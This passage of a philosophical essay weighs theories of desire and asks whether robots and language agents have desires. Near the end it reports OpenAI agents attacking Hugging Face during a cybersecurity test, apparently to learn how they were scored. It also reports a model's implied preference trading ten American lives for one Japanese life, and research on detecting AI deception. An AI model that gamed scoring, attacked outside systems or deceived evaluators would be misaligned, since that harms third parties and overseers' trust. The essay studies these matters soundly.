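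Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of the first view. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes several ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner, or an alarm clock's design to predict when it will ring. With people we usually adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We assume that a person is rational, work out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and predict that they will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way really has beliefs and desires.

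Dennett does not attribute beliefs and desires to everything whose behaviour they could explain. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilized world and believes that it is there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires to people lets us predict things we did not already know. If we hear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone agreeing that someone will bring the boss home to dinner and pick up some wine, we can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Physicists could predict the same thing by calculating the path of every particle, but Dennett thinks they would miss a real pattern if they did not see what the people wanted.

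Davidson and Lewis reached similar views by asking how we could interpret a complete stranger. Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, and asks how these facts settle what Karl believes and desires. Lewis's answer relies partly on decision theory. If Karl's arm goes up, we should credit him with beliefs and desires that make raising it a good choice. We should also credit him, as far as possible, with the beliefs and basic values we would have had in his place. Davidson holds that we have to find other people mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and mostly attracted to what is good, by our own standards. Philosophers call requirements like these principles of charity.

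Two interpretations might satisfy such principles equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses how Davidson, Lewis and Dennett each deal with this possibility. Dennett accepts that there would then be no further fact about which interpretation was right, but thinks this rarely matters in practice when we interpret people. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's test seems to make agency depend on the observer. Dennett answers that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

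Jerry Fodor defended the opposing view, that beliefs and desires are inner states with contents and causal powers. He thought of them as sentences in a language of thought. Someone believes that it is raining if the inner sentence "It is raining" is in her "belief box", and wants it to be raining if the sentence is in her "desire box". The boxes stand for different ways the mind uses a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a theory called asymmetric dependency, on which an inner word means *dog* because dogs cause us to use it, and other things, such as a fox at dusk, cause us to use it only because dogs do.

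In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore attack the principles of charity. Suppose beliefs are mostly true by definition. Then there could be other states, which they call "shmeliefs", that work exactly like beliefs but need not be mostly true, and perhaps we have those instead. Dennett argued that evolution would favour creatures with true beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply that if so, biologists could discover that our beliefs are mostly true, and this would not be a matter of interpretation. These seem to be sound objections to charity as a definition of belief, but charity might still be a good guide to what someone believes.

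The two views differ most clearly over a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. If its conversation is as sensible as a person's, Dennett's test seems to imply that it has beliefs, while Fodor would deny that it does because it does no reasoning. Lewis is harder to place. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says that his original question about Karl was too individualistic, because Karl is a member of a kind. We can therefore ask what Karl's inner states usually do in others like him, as well as how to make sense of Karl himself.

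### What each view implies about desire

Dennett's rules for interpretation connect desire with goodness. He tells us to start by attributing basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and to add desires for whatever the creature believes is good for it. Fodor and Lepore attribute to him the principle that creatures with beliefs and desires mostly want what would be good for them.

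This claim resembles the guise of the good but is weaker. Dennett says that a clam wants to avoid danger, and closing its shell is good for the clam, but it doesn't follow that the clam sees safety as good. He also allows for harmful desires if we can tell a special story about how someone came to have them. So he can give desires satisfaction conditions without giving them accuracy conditions. Whether a particular creature represents things as good would depend on whether saying so improves our interpretation of it. It might for a woman who says she was wrong to want revenge, but it adds little for Oddie's cat.

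On Fodor's view, the sentence in the desire box has a content, so desires represent in Searle's broad sense. But a sentence in that box does not present things as being so. To represent in the strict sense, a desire would have to include something more, perhaps a further inner sentence meaning that rain would be good. Whether desires include this is a question about how our minds work. Fodor said little about what puts a sentence in one box or the other, so he did not solve the problem that Smith and his critics were arguing about.

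### Why one choice fits many pairs

The woman who carried her umbrella gave rain a chance of 0.4 and getting wet a value of −10. Another woman might give rain a chance of only 0.05 but getting wet a value of −30. The expected-value formula gives her a score of −1.5 for leaving the umbrella at home and still −1 for carrying it. Both women carry their umbrellas, so we can't tell from this whether someone expects rain or just hates getting wet.

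Further choices would tell them apart.

| Choice | Chance 0.4, cost 10 | Chance 0.05, cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a heavier umbrella, at a cost of 2, or leave it | Carries it (−2 against −4) | Leaves it (−2 against −1.5) |
| Make a detour, at a cost of 20, or walk through a sprinkler that is certain to soak her | Walks through (−10 against −20) | Makes the detour (−20 against −30) |
| Get a prize if it rains, or the same prize with a known chance of 0.2 | Bets on rain | Takes the known chance |

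A woman's choice about the heavier umbrella shows only the chance she gives to rain multiplied by how bad she thinks getting wet would be. If a third woman put the chance at 0.05 and the badness at 80, the product would be 4, the same as for the first woman, and they would make the same choice about every umbrella. The sprinkler and the bet are better tests. There is no doubt about whether the sprinkler will soak her, so her choice there depends only on what she wants. The bet offers the same prize either way, so that choice depends only on what she believes.

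The sprinkler test still assumes that a soaking is equally bad whether it comes from a sprinkler or the sky, and the betting test assumes that she wants the prize as much in the rain as in the sun. If the prize is an ice cream, she might turn down the bet on rain even though she thinks rain is quite likely.

Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Leonard Savage, in 1954, worked out general methods of this kind. Ramsey began with an event that a person doesn't care about in itself. Suppose she prefers an apple to a pear, but is indifferent between two bets. One gives her the apple if the event happens and the pear if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. She must think the event is as likely as not. We can then use the event to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a plum for certain and an even chance of the apple or the pear, the plum is halfway between them in value for her. Once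 we have values for outcomes, we can infer from her bets how confident she is of other things.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there is only one set of probabilities, and one set of values apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected value. Results like this are "representation theorems". (The name means that we can represent her preferences with numbers, and has nothing to do with whether her desires represent anything.)

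The conditions are demanding. She must be able to compare any two acts, including absurd ones, and must never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When two acts would have the same result if it rained, that result must not affect her choice between them. How much she values an outcome must not depend on the circumstances in which she gets it, which rules out the problem with the ice cream.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on gambles, most people's choices did not meet all of these conditions if the outcomes were just sums of money. We could make their choices consistent by redescribing the outcomes, as Tversky suggested. But if we can do this whenever we like, we can make any choices consistent, and we can infer very little from them about what people believe and want.

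Even when someone meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem shows only that she chooses *as if* she had these beliefs and desires. For an interpretationist, choosing that way may be most of what it takes to have them, but Fodor would still want to know what caused her choices.

### Inverse planning

In daily life we manage to guess what people want after seeing them make only a few movements. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that we do this by running a theory of planning backwards. We have some idea of how a person would act if she had a certain goal, and we use this to work out which goal she probably has:

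P(goal given actions) is proportional to P(actions given goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is how likely we thought the goal was before we saw her act.

Suppose a man leaves his office and turns left. The café is two minutes away if he turns left and three if he turns right. The library is three minutes away if he turns left and two if he turns right. We assume he prefers shorter walks but sometimes takes a longer one. A common model makes the probability of each route proportional to e^(−b × minutes), where b measures how reliably he picks the shorter route. If b is 1, he turns left with probability 0.73 if he wants the café and 0.27 if he wants the library.

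| Goal | P(goal) | P(turns left given goal) | Product | P(goal given that he turned left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.365 | 0.73 |
| Library | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.27 |

If we knew that he had just eaten, we might start with a probability of 0.2 for the café. After he turned left, it would rise to about 0.4, so the library would still be more likely. The answer also depends on b. With equal starting probabilities, the café's probability after the turn is 0.95 if b is 3. If b is 0, he chooses at random and we learn nothing from his turn.

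Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 people films of a dot moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. They told people the dot was an intelligent alien with a goal. Each film stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it was less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting point.

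The researchers compared people's average answers with several models. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Goal during the path | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The dot wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

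The last model is a simple rule that does not use the earlier part of the path. It did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so the high correlations there are weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from films in which the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well. People used the earlier part of the path to choose between the goals, which the simple rule cannot explain. But no model was best in all three experiments, so the researchers had to assume that people think about goals differently in different tasks.

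These models also assume that the dot knows the whole maze, so they don't infer its beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In the study's films, a hungry student can choose from Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks, but the campus has room for only two. From his office he sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought that the Mexican truck would be behind the building. They infer the desire and the belief together, and both are about a truck that isn't there.

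The full model compares combinations of beliefs and desires by how well each predicts the student's path, given what he could see along the way. Sixteen people rated his beliefs and desires in 73 films.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes that the student's beliefs are true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes that walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
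| Uses only his direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model based on movement matched people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model did, though it needed ten weights fitted to people's ratings. The full model's success with desires came almost entirely from differences among seven broad types of film, and its predictions were no help within a type. A second experiment supports the full model more strongly. People had to work out where three hidden food carts were from the path of someone who could see them. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, while no rival did better than 0.63.

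In the full model, the student's desires are just numbers for how much he wants each kind of food. His belief about the Mexican truck is false and his desire for Mexican food is frustrated, but nothing in the model makes the desire inaccurate. This fits the view that desires have only satisfaction conditions. But it isn't evidence for that view, because he would take the same walk if he wanted Mexican food and it also seemed good to him.

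These studies measure how people attribute beliefs and desires, but not how often those attributions are correct, because a dot on a screen has no beliefs or desires. The researchers also left out five of their original 78 films because the student's path did not fit any rational plan. Real people often act irrationally, and then we have to decide whether someone has an odd goal or has made a mistake.

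### Telling goals from mistakes

Computer scientists face this problem when they try to make a machine learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program searches for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation. The usual methods assume that the person always chooses the best act, or that she chooses better acts more often, as in the café example.

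Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even if we knew what the agent would do in every situation, we couldn't work out both parts, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour.

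Simplicity alone does not rule out obviously wrong explanations, though preferring the simplest one is a natural response. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. They give three obviously wrong explanations that are about as simple as any explanation could be. Below, these are applied to the woman with the umbrella.

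| Planner | Rewards | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same things whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and carries the umbrella anyway |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does and always fails |

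The proof is that any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each explanation in the table is such a description plus a few extra lines. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that made the right explanation very short.) The second explanation resembles Smith's claim that the widower wants to do just what he is doing, and it shows why such a desire explains so little when we know nothing else about it.

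The same paper shows that we can reverse any explanation. If we reverse all the rewards and assume that she pursues the opposite of what she wants, we get the same behaviour from a program of about the same length. In the café example, this means setting b to −1. The man's left turn then makes it 73 percent likely that he wants the library. Small differences in length might still favour one explanation over its reverse, but we have no reason to expect them to favour the right one.

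Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify exactly how biased someone is in each situation, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Their claim seems plausible, but even if it is wrong, simplicity alone would not rule out the reversed explanation.

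Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer what people want from their behaviour, we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone. The assumptions play the same role as principles of charity, so the result supports Davidson and Lewis's claim that we cannot interpret anyone without such principles. Armstrong and Mindermann also compare their result with Hume's point that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is misleading, because what someone wants is a fact about them, even if we need assumptions about rationality to discover it.

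Later work has mostly studied how much one has to assume. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn simulated people's biases from data. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if someone's choices follow a rule like the one in the café example, we can recover her rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in sufficiently different environments. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it assumes we know her planner. Joey Hong and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small error about the planner can lead to an arbitrarily large error about the rewards, though they also found conditions that prevent this.

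Fodor's followers could reply that we have evidence besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take what an agent would do in every situation as given, but we can also ask how she came to be that way. A planner that ignores rewards could match the way Adams and Dickinson's rats changed after the food made them ill, but only if we added the change by hand, so the devaluation test gives us a reason to reject that explanation. The test is less useful against the reversed explanation, which predicts the same change. The other effects of desire may help there. If the man is pleased to reach the café, he probably wasn't trying to avoid it, at least if Sinhababu is right that desires cause pleasure as well as action.

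Changing what an agent believes can also help. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may want to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely. They recommend similar tests for language models, but warn that there may be no definite answer about what current models believe or want.

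## Whether artificial agents have desires

Some computer programs have parts that their designers call beliefs, desires and intentions. In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed an influential design for such programs, called the belief-desire-intention architecture, which drew on Bratman's theory that an intention is more than a belief and a desire.

### A program with labelled desires

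Suppose a program of this kind controls a robot that carries parcels around an office building. It keeps a list of beliefs, such as "the parcel is in room 2", and a list of desires, such as "the parcel is in room 5". It also has a library of plans and a note of when each plan applies. The program repeats a cycle like this one:

1. It reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. It may learn, for example, that the east corridor is blocked.
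2. It looks for plans that would fulfil a desire if its beliefs are true. Suppose it finds two, one using the west corridor and one using the lift.
3. It picks the west corridor and stores this plan as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step of the plan.
5. It drops any desire or intention that it believes it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

On the next cycle, the robot compares the corridor with the lift again only if it learns something that affects its plan. Rao and Georgeff distinguished several degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" agent also gives up the intention when it believes success is impossible, and an "open-minded" agent also gives it up when it no longer has the goal.

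A program doesn't have desires just because its programmer named a list "desires". The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers mislead themselves by giving a procedure a name like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it understood anything.

The robot's two lists do fairly well on this test. If we renamed them X and Y, we could still tell which one held the beliefs. When the sensors show that the parcel is not in room 2, the sentence about room 2 disappears from X. When they show that the parcel is not in room 5, the sentence about room 5 stays in Y, and the robot keeps working to make it true. Smith used these tendencies to distinguish belief from desire. We can also change one list without the other. If we replace "room 5" with "room 7" in Y, the robot will take the parcel to room 7, using the same beliefs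 about the corridors.

On an action-based theory of desire, then, the designers are right to use the word "desire". On theories that tie desire to pleasure, the robot has no desires, because nothing pleases or disappoints it. On Oddie's theory, it has a goal but no desire, because no part of the program presents the delivery as good.

The words "belief", "desire" and "intention" also fit many programs whose designers never used them. List quotes Tim Miller's observation that in ordinary planning programs, goals correspond to desires, intermediate states to intentions, and the model of the environment to beliefs.

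### Why a reward is not yet a goal

Nobody writes a list of desires for a system that learns by reinforcement. Programmers write a reward function, and a training procedure adjusts the system's "weights", the numbers that determine how it responds to each situation. In one of the simplest procedures, the rule after each action is

new weights = old weights + a × R × D,

where R is the reward that followed, a is a small positive number, and D is the direction of change that would most increase the probability of that action in that situation. Actions that lead to large rewards therefore become more likely. Once training is over, the system takes in a situation and produces an action. R appears only in the rule for changing the weights, so the trained system need not calculate or represent it.

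This kind of training also can't separate two goals that earn the same reward. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had been rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese, in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers concluded that it had several goals and that the context affected which one it pursued.

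Smith and colleagues doubt that a language model has the goal, in any psychological sense, of reducing "training loss", the measure of error that training brings down, though this is the obvious candidate for a built-in goal. They point out that one could equally say every animal's goal is to spread its genes, but animals think about things like food and mates instead. A trained system could still come to pursue reward itself, if it can represent how its work will be scored and if acting on that representation increased its reward in training. We can't tell whether this has happened just by reading the reward function.

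On Schroeder's theory, a creature desires p if its own representations of p drive its reward-based learning. Artificial systems learn from rewards, but the reward usually comes from a scoring program outside the system, so it is unclear whose desire this would be on the theory.

Millikan and Papineau hold that a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about, and training might give a network functions much as evolution gave them to animals. The maze network's tendency to head for the corner survived training because it led to cheese. Their theory therefore seems to imply that the network wants cheese even when it passes the cheese on its way to an empty corner. Someone who bases desire on what an agent does will say that the network wants to be in the corner.

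### The case for desires in language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires according to most theories of those states. They discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident begins with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what happens to the resident, and the language model picks out important memories and writes a plan for each day.

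One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked them what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories to this case. On the action-based theory, the resident wanted a party because it was disposed to do what would bring one about if its beliefs were true. On Dennett's and Davidson's views, it wanted one because an interpreter would find it hard to make sense of its conversations without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that its "language of thought" was English, and the sentences in its memory had contents and affected what it did, which is most of what Fodor required.

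Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find fewer grounds for desire on theories that require feeling. If wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, and the artificial agent can't be conscious, then it seems to want nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel's view, on which belief partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, would make the agent at best a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty without any pleasure. They add that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

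These replies give some reason to doubt that desire requires pleasure, but they don't show that a language agent feels pleasure. Few experts think that current systems feel anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent probability that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024.

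The argument from Fodor's theory is weaker than it looks, because Fodor put beliefs and desires in separate "boxes". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the resident's desire for a party with a sentence like "You desire that there be a party", stored in the same memory as its beliefs. Taken at face value, this sentence is a belief about what the resident desires. A defender can answer that it functions as a desire, because the program passes it to the language model, which then plans a party. That seems a fair answer, but it relies on the sentence's function rather than its presence in memory.

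List, writing about AI systems in general, treats the success of belief-desire explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He answers the objection that an AI system is only an algorithm by saying that a person is likewise a collection of cells, and that both can also be described correctly at a higher level. On his test, a mental state causes an action if the agent would not have acted without the state and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. The party goal would probably pass this test, since a resident without it would have had no reason to invite the whole town.

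To show that language models might have beliefs, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs about the world would help a model predict text, and Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that track places and times. This is much better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because a model may need something like a map to predict a conversation about getting from Prague to Toronto, but it does not need to want to go anywhere.

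### Roles, contexts and inconsistent answers

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest understanding what a language model says as role-play. On this view, a chatbot that writes that it longs to see the ocean is producing what a certain character would say. Freire and colleagues endorse this description and find no strong evidence that language models really have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

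Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's approach but explain why it is difficult to apply to language models. If we know any two of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often work out the third. With animals, we can start by safely guessing that they want things like food and escape from danger. With language models, we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires, so many combinations of the two would fit their behavior.

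It is also hard to change one of these and hold the others fixed. Adams and Dickinson could make a rat dislike a food without changing what it knew about the lever. If a language model behaves differently after researchers change its instructions, they may have changed its beliefs, given it a part to play, or given it a reason to mislead them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training a model on documents that describe a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails to give the model the intended belief, particularly if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to find out what the model believes.

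It is also hard to tell what a model wants if it only converses, because it does nothing besides produce words. If a man says he has given up cake and then eats some, we have a good idea of what he wanted, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use software tools, because these agents' actions can conflict with what they say.

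The role-play objection is less persuasive for such agents. We know that an actor playing Othello doesn't want to kill anyone, because he takes care not to hurt the actress and goes home after the show. His other desires limit what he does in the role. The resident of Smallville had no life outside its role, and its goal organised everything it did about the party. Even if we call this role-play, we still need the goal to explain its actions.

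The objection does raise the question of what has the desire. Two residents of Smallville may have opposite goals even though the same language model generates both their plans. This is consistent if each agent consists of the model together with that resident's memory and instructions. List similarly attributes free will to the whole system, not to the computer that runs it. But then the party goal belongs to the resident, and we still don't know whether the language model has any preferences that stay the same across roles.

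### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as one in which the model receives a pet parrot. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the two options in both orders, which gave them a probability for each choice. They then looked for utilities that would fit these probabilities, using the formula

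P(x over y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y))),

where m is the average utility of an outcome, v is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each v is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as they should according to decision theory. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Disturbingly, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for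 one Japanese life.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them. But the paper argues that there is a gap between these utilities and behaviour, so an outcome that a model ranks highly may not work as an incentive.

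A gap of this kind would not be surprising, because a model could answer such questions consistently without wanting anything. If it had learned what people generally consider good, it could rank 500 outcomes by that standard, just as it could rank 500 cities by population. The experiment by Mazeika and colleagues therefore does not show whether a model wants an outcome or only believes that it is good. On Gregory's theory the two may differ little, since he thinks a desire is a belief about reasons, but a Humean needs evidence that the ranking moves the model to act.

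Combining the two orders can also make a model appear indifferent between two outcomes when it is responding to their position, since a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the method of asking, the assigned persona and the framing of the task. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent models' values appear depends strongly on the method of asking, and Gu and colleagues, who found that the preferences models state differ substantially from those their choices reveal.

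People's stated preferences often differ from their choices too. As *Alignment Revisited* (2025) explains, what people say they prefer tends to reflect their ideals or what others approve of. So the mismatch between what models say they prefer and what they choose doesn't show that they have no desires, but it is a good reason to pay more attention to choices that have consequences.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) report three experiments of this kind on 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate work, explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts over badly written ones. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The researchers say that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences they found, including one for leisure.

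The models may have picked up a taste for leisure from human writing, but that would not rule out a desire, since people pick up many of their desires from one another. The preference's other effects on a model's behavior matter more. If a model would solve an extra problem to get the task it prefers, or would stop doing so once the task became unattractive, we would have much better evidence of a desire than its choice between two tasks on a list.

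### Measuring goals in behaviour and inside the system

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure only the second kind of failure. The researchers test a model on parts of a task to find out what it can do, then compare its performance on the whole task with what it could have achieved by using these abilities fully. Suppose a model has to find the tallest of several blocks, each measurement is slightly inaccurate, and the model has shown that it can take many measurements and average them. If it measures each block only once and then guesses, it gets a low score. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

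On an action-based theory, a low score could mean that the model only weakly wants to do what it has been told. But a model could also score low because it fails to combine skills that it has shown separately, or because training has taught it to finish quickly, and the score can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can also study a system's internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines what an agent's internal states represent and also tests its behaviour, by changing its surroundings in controlled ways and giving it tasks with several goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs called probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

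Freire and colleagues point out that we may be able to read information from a system's internal states even if the system doesn't use it. To find out whether it does, we have to alter those states and see what changes. They describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model predicted different moves. The representation resembles a belief, since it concerns where the pieces are.

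Turner and colleagues did something similar for a goal, finding eleven parts of the maze network that tracked the location of the cheese. By changing the activity in these parts, they could partly control where the network went. This meets List's test for a cause better than any probe does. It doesn't settle whether the altered state was a desire, because the network might have kept the same goal but had false information about where the cheese was. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need a system whose goal we could change without changing its information, as we can with the parcel robot.

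Mazeika and colleagues instead changed a language model's preferences by training it further to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered. The result shows that a model's preferences can change together systematically, but further training might alter its beliefs about what people value as well as anything it wants.

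### A motive attributed to current agents

Investigators already explain what AI agents do by attributing motives to them. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

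The evidence for this is the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR used other AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and judged it the main motive of about 60. They judged that about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work, though METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

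### What each theory requires

The table lists what each of the main theories requires for a system to desire some outcome p.

| Theory of desire | What a system would need | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | A disposition to do whatever it believes will bring p about | Clear for the parcel robot and good for the Smallville resident; weaker for preferences that models only state |
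| Interpretation (Dennett, Davidson) | Behaviour that makes good sense if it wants p | Good for agents that pursue a goal over many steps; poor where answers change with the wording of a question |
| Inner representation (Fodor) | An inner state with the content p that works as a desire | The robot has one; probes can predict language models' utilities, but this does not show that the models use them |
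| Pleasure-based (Strawson) | A disposition to feel pleasure when it seems that p | No good evidence of pleasure in any of these systems |
| Motivation with feeling and attention (Sinhababu) | A state that moves it towards p, directs its attention and causes pleasure or displeasure | Goals affect what Smallville residents attend to; no good evidence of the feelings |
| Reward-based learning (Schroeder) | Its own representations of p driving its learning | Many systems learn from reward, but the reward usually comes from outside them |
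| Biological function (Millikan, Papineau), extended to training | A state that exists because states like it brought p about | Training may supply the history, but the maze network often went somewhere else |
| Appearance of the good (Stampe, Oddie) | p appearing good to it, whatever it believes | Models' choices fit this theory, but fit equally well if nothing appears good to them |
| Belief about reasons (Gregory) | A belief that it has some reason to bring p about | Models can rank outcomes consistently, but what they say they prefer often differs from what they choose |
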